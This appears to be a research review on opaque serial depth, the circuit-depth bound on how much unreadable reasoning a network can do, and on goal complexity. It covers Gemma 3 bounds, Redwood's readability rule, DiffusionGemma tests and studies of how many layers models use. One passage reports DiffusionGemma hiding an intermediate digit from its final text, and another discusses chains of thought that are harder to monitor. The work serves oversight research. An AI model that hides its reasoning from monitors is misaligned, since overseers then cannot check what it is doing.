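Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory, to measure serial computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which is how long the calculation would take with a separate processor for every gate. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what counts as one layer, or whether a complicated layer should count for more than a simple one.

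Many circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one:

depth(f) = min { longest path in C : C computes f and size(C) ≤ poly(S) }.

Here S is the number of weights in the network, and poly(S) means some fixed power of S. Without this limit on size, a circuit could store the right answer to every possible input and look it up. A lookup table for n input numbers needs only about n levels of gates, but the number of gates grows exponentially with n. The limit makes little difference for today's transformers, because their inputs contain far more numbers than the network has levels, so a lookup table would be deeper than the network.

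Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden neurons replace negative sums with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
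| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 9. Adding four numbers takes two levels because each gate can add only two at a time. Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, so widening a layer adds little depth. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the depth would rise only to 25.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network is probably intractable. But the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, just as the length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

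We define opaque serial depth by marking the points in the computation that people can read, including the model's input and output. Each readable point is a function of the readable points that feed into it, and the opaque serial depth is the largest circuit depth among these functions. If every token in the chain of thought is readable, the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass through the network, however long the model reasons.

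### The bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google whose designs are public. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can look back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers adds 169 levels. The other four can look back over the whole text and add 151 + 2·log₂T levels each, where T is the number of tokens. Reading the input and producing the output add another 48, so the total is

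22 · 169 + 4 · (151 + 2·log₂T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8·log₂T.

At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂T is 15 and the bound is 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because depth depends mostly on the number of layers.

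We shouldn't think of these levels as steps of reasoning, since almost half of the 169 levels in a layer of the smallest model come from normalisation, which only rescales numbers. In work from the nonprofit Redwood Research, Sheffield and colleagues remove much of this by counting differently. They allow a gate to calculate any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several operations, and they do most of the normalisation in parallel with other work. Their bound for the same model is 1,954, less than half of Google's. Both bounds are valid, but we can only compare models if we count the same way for each. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret design should report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

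Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that calculates a bound on a network's depth from its code in seconds. For Gemma 3, its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are probably shallower than other models. The software's bound was 4,096 for their example and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, their example had only 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which could explain more than half of the difference.

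### How the bound grows in other designs

The table's formula for each type of network shows which changes would matter most. L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token, T is the number of tokens, and R is the number of hidden reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L · (log T + log D) |
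| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | R · L · (log T + log D) |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a hidden chain of steps can run through the whole text. Doubling the length of a long text roughly doubles the bound for a recurrent network, but adds only 8 levels for Gemma 3 1B. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. If people can't read these states, 1,000 steps of such reasoning multiply the bound by 1,000, to about 4.5 million for a network like Gemma 3 1B. If a model can also store unreadable states in a permanent memory and build on them later, these quantities set no limit.

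Recurrent networks aren't always this deep, because circuit depth depends on the function a network computes, and engineers can run the same function in many ways. Mamba, for example, is recurrent and normally updates an internal state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore find it only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

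### Whether DiffusionGemma's states are readable

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. It fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, instead of writing one token at a time. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. This vector is an average of the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

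In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between steps. If they can't, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 steps and the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure of 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model with the same basic design. If they can, the path ends after each step and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

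The ratio of 28.6 is approximate. It assumes 48 steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce its depth to about a third of the maximum. The ratio at 48 steps is probably too low, because the software counts a sorting procedure that adds no real depth to mixture-of-experts models. This probably inflates the figure for the ordinary Gemma model more, since that model sorts the whole text while each DiffusionGemma step sorts only one block.

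To test whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3%, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then looked at which tokens were kept as the model answered 800 user prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token in the same position or a nearby one. Most of what passes between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the final text.

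This is good evidence that the states are largely readable, but it isn't conclusive. The reduced vectors still contain the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could carry more information than the tokens alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the result may depend on how this model was trained.

The final text can leave out some of the reasoning. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 never appeared in the answer. In standard monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma's written output was still about as informative to other models as Gemma 4's. However, those outputs covered many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes its tokens.

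### Redwood's stricter rule

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points count as readable. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what it writes, or considering whether training pushed that part of the model to imitate human writing.

In work first published on Redwood's blog in September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues turned the second suggestion into a fixed rule. A point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Developers must not then add outputs that had no meaning in that material, or change the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. Training also must not send error signals backwards through the tokens, because this could give them meanings that people don't share. They also replaced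 the limit on circuit size with a maximum of 10²⁶ gates, since "some fixed power of S" has no definite meaning for a single network.

The two groups disagree about some designs, such as one in which the model feeds back a mixture of several likely tokens at each step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures when it learned from human text. Over 1,000 reasoning steps, the depths they measure would differ by a factor of 1,000.

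They also class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, despite the tests by Engels and colleagues. They think interpreting a model's internal states is worthwhile but unlikely to replace a written chain of thought, and they expect it to work less well on larger models.

Redwood's rule depends only on the planned design and training method, not on how readable the model's text turns out to be. If reinforcement learning gradually turned the chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth under this rule would stay the same. A low value therefore has to be paired with direct tests of whether people can follow what the model writes.

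### Depth in current models

For standard transformers, the depth that Sheffield and colleagues calculate is roughly

L · (4·log₂D + log₂T + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 1,976, close to their detailed figure of 1,954. Across open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, depth closely follows the number of layers. None that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. The researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

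Depth in these models has also grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If developers increase active weights with the square root of training compute, depth rises with the eighth root of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an outlier because each of its 61 layers contains two repetitive normalisation procedures. Each procedure adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. But a procedure works on only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it could hardly support any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition. Without these procedures, the longest path is 25% shorter.

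Depth may not keep growing slowly, because developers can also add it by running the same layers several times before producing each token, a design called a looped transformer. The machine learning researcher Raschka notes that the repeated layers add hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, but increasing the number of loops is easier than building a deeper network.

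OpenAI reportedly used this design for part of its Astra model, which alarmed AI safety experts in September 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the depth of its current models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That is reassuring compared with the thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Astra's chain of thought is also substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth may be part of the reason, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

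Some researchers want much deeper networks. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) notes that leading models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier. It reports that more depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, and projects a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection is very uncertain because it covers a millionfold increase in compute. A gain of that size would give developers a strong reason to increase depth faster than they have so far.

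Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish a policy on designs that could make reasoning harder to monitor, with opaque serial depth as the basic measure. The policy would also state what test results would persuade the company that a deeper design was still easy enough to monitor.

### Parallel time and logical depth

Circuit depth limits the time needed to compute a function when many processors work in parallel. Logical depth is the running time of a near-shortest program for a single object. One can be high while the other is low.

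The pi string is logically deep at low significance levels because short programs that print it take a trillion steps, but a circuit with the million digits built in has depth zero. A model might also use every layer to work out whether a number is prime and then write "yes". The string "yes" is still logically shallow, because a tiny program prints it immediately.

Proving that a string is logically deep is easier than proving that it is shallow, but the reverse is true for circuits. One shallow circuit that computes a function is enough to show that the function is shallow, while proving that a function needs a deep circuit is usually far beyond current mathematics. For monitoring, an upper bound on depth is more useful than a lower bound, because a developer wants to know that the hidden part of the reasoning can't be too long.

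In an earlier paper, *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) tried to combine the two ideas. They conjectured that most real-world data has large "non-parallelizable logical depth", meaning that its shortest descriptions take a long time to run, however many processors we use. They also conjectured that, among networks with the same Kolmogorov complexity, those with more layers compute functions with more of this depth. Together, these conjectures would explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones.

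Hoang and Guerraoui's main evidence concerns P versus NC, the open question of whether every problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time can, with enough processors, be solved in time that grows only with some power of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a billion bits, that logarithm is about 30. They reason that if the answer were yes, networks with far more than 30 layers should have little advantage. Networks with more than 1,200 layers were still improving, and they take this as strong evidence that some problems can't be sped up in this way.

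This argument is weak because the definition allows any fixed power of the logarithm, and 30³ is already 27,000. Extra layers might also help for other reasons, such as making a good solution easier to find in training. The fractal, one of Hoang and Guerraoui's examples of a deep object, is doubtful because a computer can often calculate each point of a fractal separately. They acknowledge that their central notion still needs a rigorous definition. Circuit depth makes the parallel part precise, but it does not require the circuit to be a short description of anything, so the Gemma figures are not evidence for or against the conjecture.

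### Capacity without content

Opaque serial depth also doesn't measure how much work happens at each level. Two systems can have similar depth even if one does a million times as much hidden computing in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the total number of operations in any part of a system that communicates without readable text. This total would rise sharply if many models began to exchange unreadable states, while depth might change little if each model already had a long hidden chain of its own.

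Neither research group gives a depth above which a model becomes dangerous. Setting one would require knowing how many levels a harmful plan takes, and that number probably depends on what the model has already learned, because a model that has memorised a plan needs very little depth to recall it.

The bound also doesn't show whether a model uses its hidden steps to plan or to check its grammar. In practice, researchers calculate it from the network's design without using the values of the weights, so Gemma 3 1B had the same bound of 4,490 before training, when its weights were random and it could not complete a sentence.

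## How much of its depth a trained network uses

Researchers test how many of a trained network's layers are useful by reading the network's internal state after each layer, or by skipping layers and seeing what changes.

### Information that a restricted predictor can extract

The pixels of a photo already contain all the information a network needs to recognise the cat in it. By Shannon's measure, the layers can't add any information about the cat, but they can make the existing information easier to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information to measure how usable the information is.

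V is the set of predictors we allow, such as all linear formulas. The V-information from X to Y is the number of bits that seeing X saves when the best predictor in V has to predict Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the average number of bits needed to encode Y with the best predictor in V that doesn't see X. H_V(Y | X) is the same average for the best predictor in V that sees X. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For an encrypted message, V-information is close to zero with any realistic V, and decrypting the message raises it. Computation can therefore create V-information, which is impossible with Shannon's measure.

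For example, suppose X is two fair coin tosses and Y records whether they differ. The tosses determine Y, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But no linear formula in the two tosses predicts Y better than a constant guess, so the linear V-information is zero. If a layer compares the tosses and stores the result as a number, the linear V-information rises to its maximum.

### Scoring the features of an image classifier

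Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* to score how much processing a feature needs. They trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They then broke down the activity of its second-to-last layer into 10,000 recurring patterns, about five times the number of neurons in that layer, and treated each pattern as a feature.

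For each feature z, they tested how well a linear readout could recover it at n points in the network:

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I_V(layer ℓ → z).

With their choice of V, the V-information is the variance of the feature multiplied by R², the share of that variance the readout explains. If the variance is 1, a feature that is readable everywhere scores close to 0, and one that is readable only at the last of ten points scores about 0.9. (One sentence in the paper reverses the scale, but the formula and the appendix agree that high scores mean complex features.)

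The simple features included sky, grass, lines and watermarks, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. Complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

Each block of a ResNet adds its output to a copy of its input, so information can pass through unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, the copy contained nearly all the information after the third block. The 100 most complex features built up gradually, through both the copies and the blocks' new outputs.

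By the end of training, simple features contributed more to a class's score than complex ones did. This difference had not yet appeared after the first epoch. Complex features still mattered as a group, because accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers removed them.

Most surprisingly, the average complexity of the most important 1% of features fell during training. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. However, they extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the fall may partly reflect a change in which features ranked as important. They also assume that every layer stores features in the form best suited to a linear readout. When this is false, as they acknowledge it clearly is early in training, the score overestimates complexity.

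Later work on vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, supports parts of this account. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that neurons in later layers respond to more complex images in every model tested except DINOv2, where complexity peaked in the middle layers, fell, then rose again at the end.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) tracked the layer at which each feature was easiest to detect. Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards later ones, mostly at the start of training. This shift, seen in a different type of network, is in the direction sedimentation would predict.

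### Skipping layers in language models

In a transformer, each token has a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers can skip a layer by leaving out its addition. They can also apply the model's final output step to the vector at any layer to see which token it would predict. This technique is called the logit lens.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers and measured the effect on later layers and on the model's predictions, mainly using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, although it mattered about as much for the token being predicted. Except for a few at the very top, layers in the second half also had almost no effect on later tokens. Layers in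 the second half seem to refine the current prediction rather than compute results that the model reuses.

Csordás and colleagues then used linear maps to try to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, the middle of one network corresponded to the middle of the other. This suggests that the larger, deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers.

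Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, reach a compatible conclusion from measurements of the loss. They fitted a formula to about 200 published training results and found that doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers changed the state by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that most layers make similar, imperfect corrections whose errors partly cancel out.

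If so, 60 layers are far from a chain of 60 different steps. But the steps in such a chain could also change the state by equal amounts. And a long computation that happens on one token in ten thousand would barely affect an average over all tokens.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

Csordás and colleagues gave each problem a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

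*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) defines a network's effective depth as the layer at which it switches from computing to refining. The study measured this in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and in versions trained to write long chains of thought. Effective depth was a similar fraction of the network across model sizes. The versions trained for long reasoning didn't use more of their layers, which suggests that their better results came from writing longer chains of thought.

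The table shows the effective depth of two of the models by three measures, on everyday text (HellaSwag), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME 2024).

| Model | Measure | Everyday text | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B (28 layers) | Layers start to reinforce the state | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| | Distance from final prediction halves | 20 | 1 | 24 |
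| | Top five tokens start to match | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (64 layers) | Layers start to reinforce the state | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Distance from final prediction halves | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Top five tokens start to match | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Difficulty has little effect on the depth used in most rows, but the share of the network that the larger model uses ranges from about 70% to more than 90% depending on the measure. The smaller model also supposedly completes its computation for school maths problems at layer 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

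In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty more tightly. The models read short family stories and had to name the relationship between two people in a single token, so they could not write out any working. Finding the relationship took two to ten steps, depending on the story. In several of the larger models, which had 7 to 14 billion weights, correct answers to easier stories appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier than correct answers to harder ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

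Curth and colleagues also replaced one internal state at a time with the state from a slightly different story, to see where information about each relationship went. Pretrained models generally started combining information at earlier layers when the story was longer. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed such effects by averaging over many tokens and defining difficulty loosely.

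A network that reasons step by step might still need few extra layers for these stories, because combining relationships in pairs takes one round for two relationships and only four rounds for ten. A flat depth score is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't combining intermediate results.

Training can strengthen the link between difficulty and depth. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the stories and found that correct answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, but only when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more layers for deeper steps, whereas fine-tuning a Llama model mostly didn't have this effect. So although today's pretrained models have a low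 effective depth, a model trained differently might not.

### The layer at which a prediction settles

Other studies measure depth for individual tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens, which gets a prediction from each layer by applying a small trained correction and then the model's output step. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact that was three tokens long, the first, second and third tokens emerged at about layers 27, 20 and 12. The earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

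Lucky guesses may partly explain why common words seem to be predicted early. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, whatever the text, and about 80% of those differed from the final layer's prediction. When a default guess of "the" happens to be right, the method counts the word as predicted early. Gupta and colleagues found a similar order when they used the last layer at which a token became the top prediction, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole difference.

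In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use settling to score whole answers. For each token, they compare the logit lens prediction at each layer with the final one and record the first layer at which the distance between them falls to 0.5 or below. They call a token deep-thinking if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, which means layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B. An answer's score, the deep-thinking ratio, is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking.

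Across eight model variants and four sets of maths and science questions, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for answer length. Each correlation is based on only five points, because the researchers sorted the answers into five groups and compared the groups' averages. On one set of problems, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence they chose with KL divergence changed the ratio's correlation from 0.87 to −0.70.

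A higher ratio doesn't mean the model did more computing in total. On one geometry problem, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while a wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the correct one. Setting GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning effort also lowered the ratio while improving accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens, and warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

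### Late readings that need little computation

There are at least three ways something can become readable late in these readouts without having taken a lot of computing.

The network may have computed the feature early but stored it in a form the readout can't detect. In the coin example, suppose layer 3 works out whether the tosses differ but stores the answer as the combination of two other numbers, one of them random. A linear readout of those numbers can't recover the answer until a later layer combines them. The logit lens can miss even a linear code if it differs from the one the output step uses. Curth and colleagues found that answers became readable at quite different depths in model families with similar designs, and they attribute this to differences in training.

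Järve and colleagues therefore apply the feature detector from one layer to the others, train a new detector at every layer, and keep the better match. This catches many features that have changed form, but misses any that the new detector doesn't find.

How strongly a network represents a feature can also be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that learned several features equally well but represented the simpler or earlier-learned ones more strongly. According to *Representation biases* (2025), networks tend to spread complex features over more dimensions, so each explains less of the overall activity. Fel and colleagues traced features through the network with a similarity score that favours strong signals, so a complex feature could seem absent from an early block when it was only weakly represented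 there.

A transformer can also work out an answer at an earlier token and leave it there until a layer near the top copies it to the last position. The logit lens at the last position would then show the answer appearing at, say, layer 30, even though computing it may have taken only a few layers.

Even when information can be found at an early layer, the network may carry it forward without using it. In Phi-4-Reasoning, logit-lens accuracy on the ten-step stories reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the final layer. The final prediction was often a blank to fill in, probably because the model was producing a different format.

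### What would show a long internal computation

Stronger evidence would require identifying the intermediate results and showing that each depends on the one before. Suppose a prompt lists twenty numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. The model has to start at box 3, follow the numbers for six steps and give the final box in one token. If it works step by step, researchers should be able to find the number of the second box in the chain at one layer, the third at a later layer, and so on.

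They would then have to replace the third box with a different one at the layer where it appears. The later boxes and the answer should change to those reached from the replacement. The same change should have no effect if it is made after the model has used the third box. Longer chains should need more layers, while prompts of the same length that state the answer outright should not. The boxes should also be new in every prompt, so that the model can't rely on memory.

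Even then, the number of steps in the problem could overstate the depth. A network could first work out where two steps lead from every box, then use those results to find where four steps lead, and reach the answer in about three rounds. Researchers would have to count the dependent stages they find in the network.

Of these studies, the experiments by Curth and colleagues come closest to showing that a model combines relationships on the way to its answer. In their fine-tuned models, information about earlier relationships passed through the tokens for later ones before reaching the answer, as it would if the model were combining them. But they only traced where the information went and did not identify the intermediate answers.

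A failed search would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network might store the results in a form nobody thought to look for. So a developer who needs a limit on hidden reasoning can't use a low effective depth in place of the architectural bound.

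## Measuring the complexity of a goal

A developer can know how long a model can reason without knowing what the reasoning is for. An agent's goal complexity is the length of the shortest description, in a specified language, of what the agent pursues. Alignment researchers have made strong claims about it, including that human values need a long description and that training favours goals with short ones. They support these claims mostly with arguments and thought experiments.

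### What the complexity of value claim covers

*Complexity of value*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, describes a developer who has to finish an AI's goal before switching the AI on, after which it can't learn from people. It claims that this goal would have to contain a lot of information, because no short description leads to results that people would accept.

The main example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail. An AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could change little else, because freer people are usually happier. But a much more powerful AI could produce more happiness by filling the world with brains set to maximum pleasure.

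The claim does not imply that an AI would be hostile, or that it could not understand what people value. It also allows for short instructions that refer to people, such as "find out what they want, and ask if you are unsure". Human values could have high Kolmogorov complexity on their own but low complexity given enough information about humans. But *complexity of value* adds that nobody knows a short rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them.

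The article breaks the claim into three parts: values contain many independent facts, no clever principle compresses them, and they are fragile. Fragility means an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95%. For example, the missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious.

The argument against compression is the same counting argument that applies to coin tosses. The article puts the share of 1,000-byte strings with a 990-byte description at less than 1 in 1,024, but that is roughly the figure for saving 10 bits. For saving 10 bytes, it is less than 1 in 10²³. However, the argument applies only to strings picked at random, and human values are the product of evolution and culture. The same reasoning would suggest that the pi string has no short program, although it does have one.

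*Complexity of value* describes a possible exception, a Turing machine with perhaps 100 states that might simulate one evolutionary history after another until it found a species similar to humans. If the machine used two symbols, its table of rules would take about 1,700 bits, compared with 8,000 bits for a 1,000-byte definition. The article excludes this solution because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

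The claim is therefore about the shortest description that a practical computer could use. If the 100-state machine exists, human values have low Kolmogorov complexity but possibly large time-bounded depth.

It is also unclear how much of a person's complexity belongs to their values. Someone with Tourette syndrome may swear involuntarily without valuing it, so a complete description of their behaviour would include details that a description of their values should leave out.

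### Complex values and complex outcomes

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and decision theory, distinguishes the complexity of a value from the complexity of the outcome it leads to. Winning at Go is a simple goal, but programs that play Go well are large. A complex value can also lead to a simple outcome, as when a judge applies a thousand pages of law and returns the single word "guilty".

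Kolmogorov complexity makes the relationship more precise. If a goal and the set of possible outcomes both have short descriptions, then so does the best outcome. A short program can list all the outcomes, score each one and print the first with the highest score:

K(best outcome) ≤ K(goal) + K(set of outcomes) + a constant.

A short program could play perfect chess, but it would be unrealistically slow. In the real world, simple goals can still lead to complicated plans, because the plans have to fit the circumstances. For example, a plan to settle a galaxy would depend on where its stars are, and that information comes from the galaxy rather than the goal.

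Some goals are long to state, and others are short to state but deep to work out.

| Goal | Bits needed to state it | Work needed to find out what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Print a million zeros | Few | Little |
| Reproduce a particular list of a million coin tosses | About a million | Little |
| Play perfect chess | Few | Enormous |

If a goal is long, the developer's problem is getting enough of the right information into the model. If it is short but deep, the developer can state it exactly and still be unable to predict what the AI will do or check whether it has done well. Human values may present both problems.

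### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

Developers could try to avoid writing down a long goal by having an AI infer it from what people do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that people make mistakes, so their behaviour does not always show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether a preference for simple explanations could solve this problem. They use three terms:

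- The policy, π, gives the agent's action in every situation.
- The reward, R, gives each action in each situation a value from −1 to 1.
- The planner, p, turns any reward into a policy. It contains all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases.

A planner p and a reward R together explain the policy π if p(R) = π. For example, suppose an agent always picks option A over option B. Many planner-reward pairs explain this behavior, including the four in the table.

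| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the first option on the menu, which is A | 0 | 1 |

If the explanation in the first row is right, a helpful assistant should give the agent A. If the second or fourth is right, it should give the agent B, and if the third is right, it doesn't matter which. We can test the fourth explanation by putting B first on the menu. But no choice between A and B can distinguish the other three, because under all three the agent always chooses A.

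The first three rows are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which we can construct for any policy. We can use a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. We can also give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to everything else, and use a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Or we can negate that reward and use a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

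These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation of the policy. Suppose the intended explanation of a person's behaviour, the one that correctly separates wishes from mistakes, takes a million bits. A program for a degenerate pair can include those million bits, run the intended planner on the intended reward to get the policy, and then build the pair from that policy alone. The extra code might take 100 bits. The same method works with the shortest explanation, so every degenerate pair would be within about 100 bits of the minimum.

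Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that the intended pair has nearly the same complexity as a pair with the opposite reward. An AI that chose that pair instead could work against everything the person wants.

Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. One of the measures they consider is

Kt(p, R) = min { length of p's program + length of R's program + log(running time) }.

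The planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy, so it still scores close to the minimum. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because one degenerate planner-reward pair has an empty reward and another has a trivial planner.

This is a serious problem for measuring the complexity of an agent's goal from its behaviour. The same behaviour can be explained by a reward that takes a few bits to describe or by one that contains the entire policy and might take a million.

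### Whether the intended explanation could be the shortest

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that they are shorter than the intended pair. Which pair is shorter matters because a simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. Even a gap of 100 bits in a million would make the shorter explanation about 10³⁰ times as likely, and changing the language can change which one is shorter.

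Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair's complexity is well above the minimum. Their best argument is that the intended pair has to contain enough information to calculate the size of every human mistake in every situation. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs imply either no mistakes or equally bad ones everywhere. If there is no short way to calculate the mistakes from the policy, the intended pair must contain a lot of extra information.

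They also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wishes from mistakes, but have not found one.

Critics of the conjecture reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by running the intended planner on the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would need extra code to discard part of the explanation. This seems plausible for a chess program, since the shortest way to generate its moves probably includes a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions.

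The critics also think the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events with laws and initial conditions, and we could construct degenerate explanations of the same events, such as an initially empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

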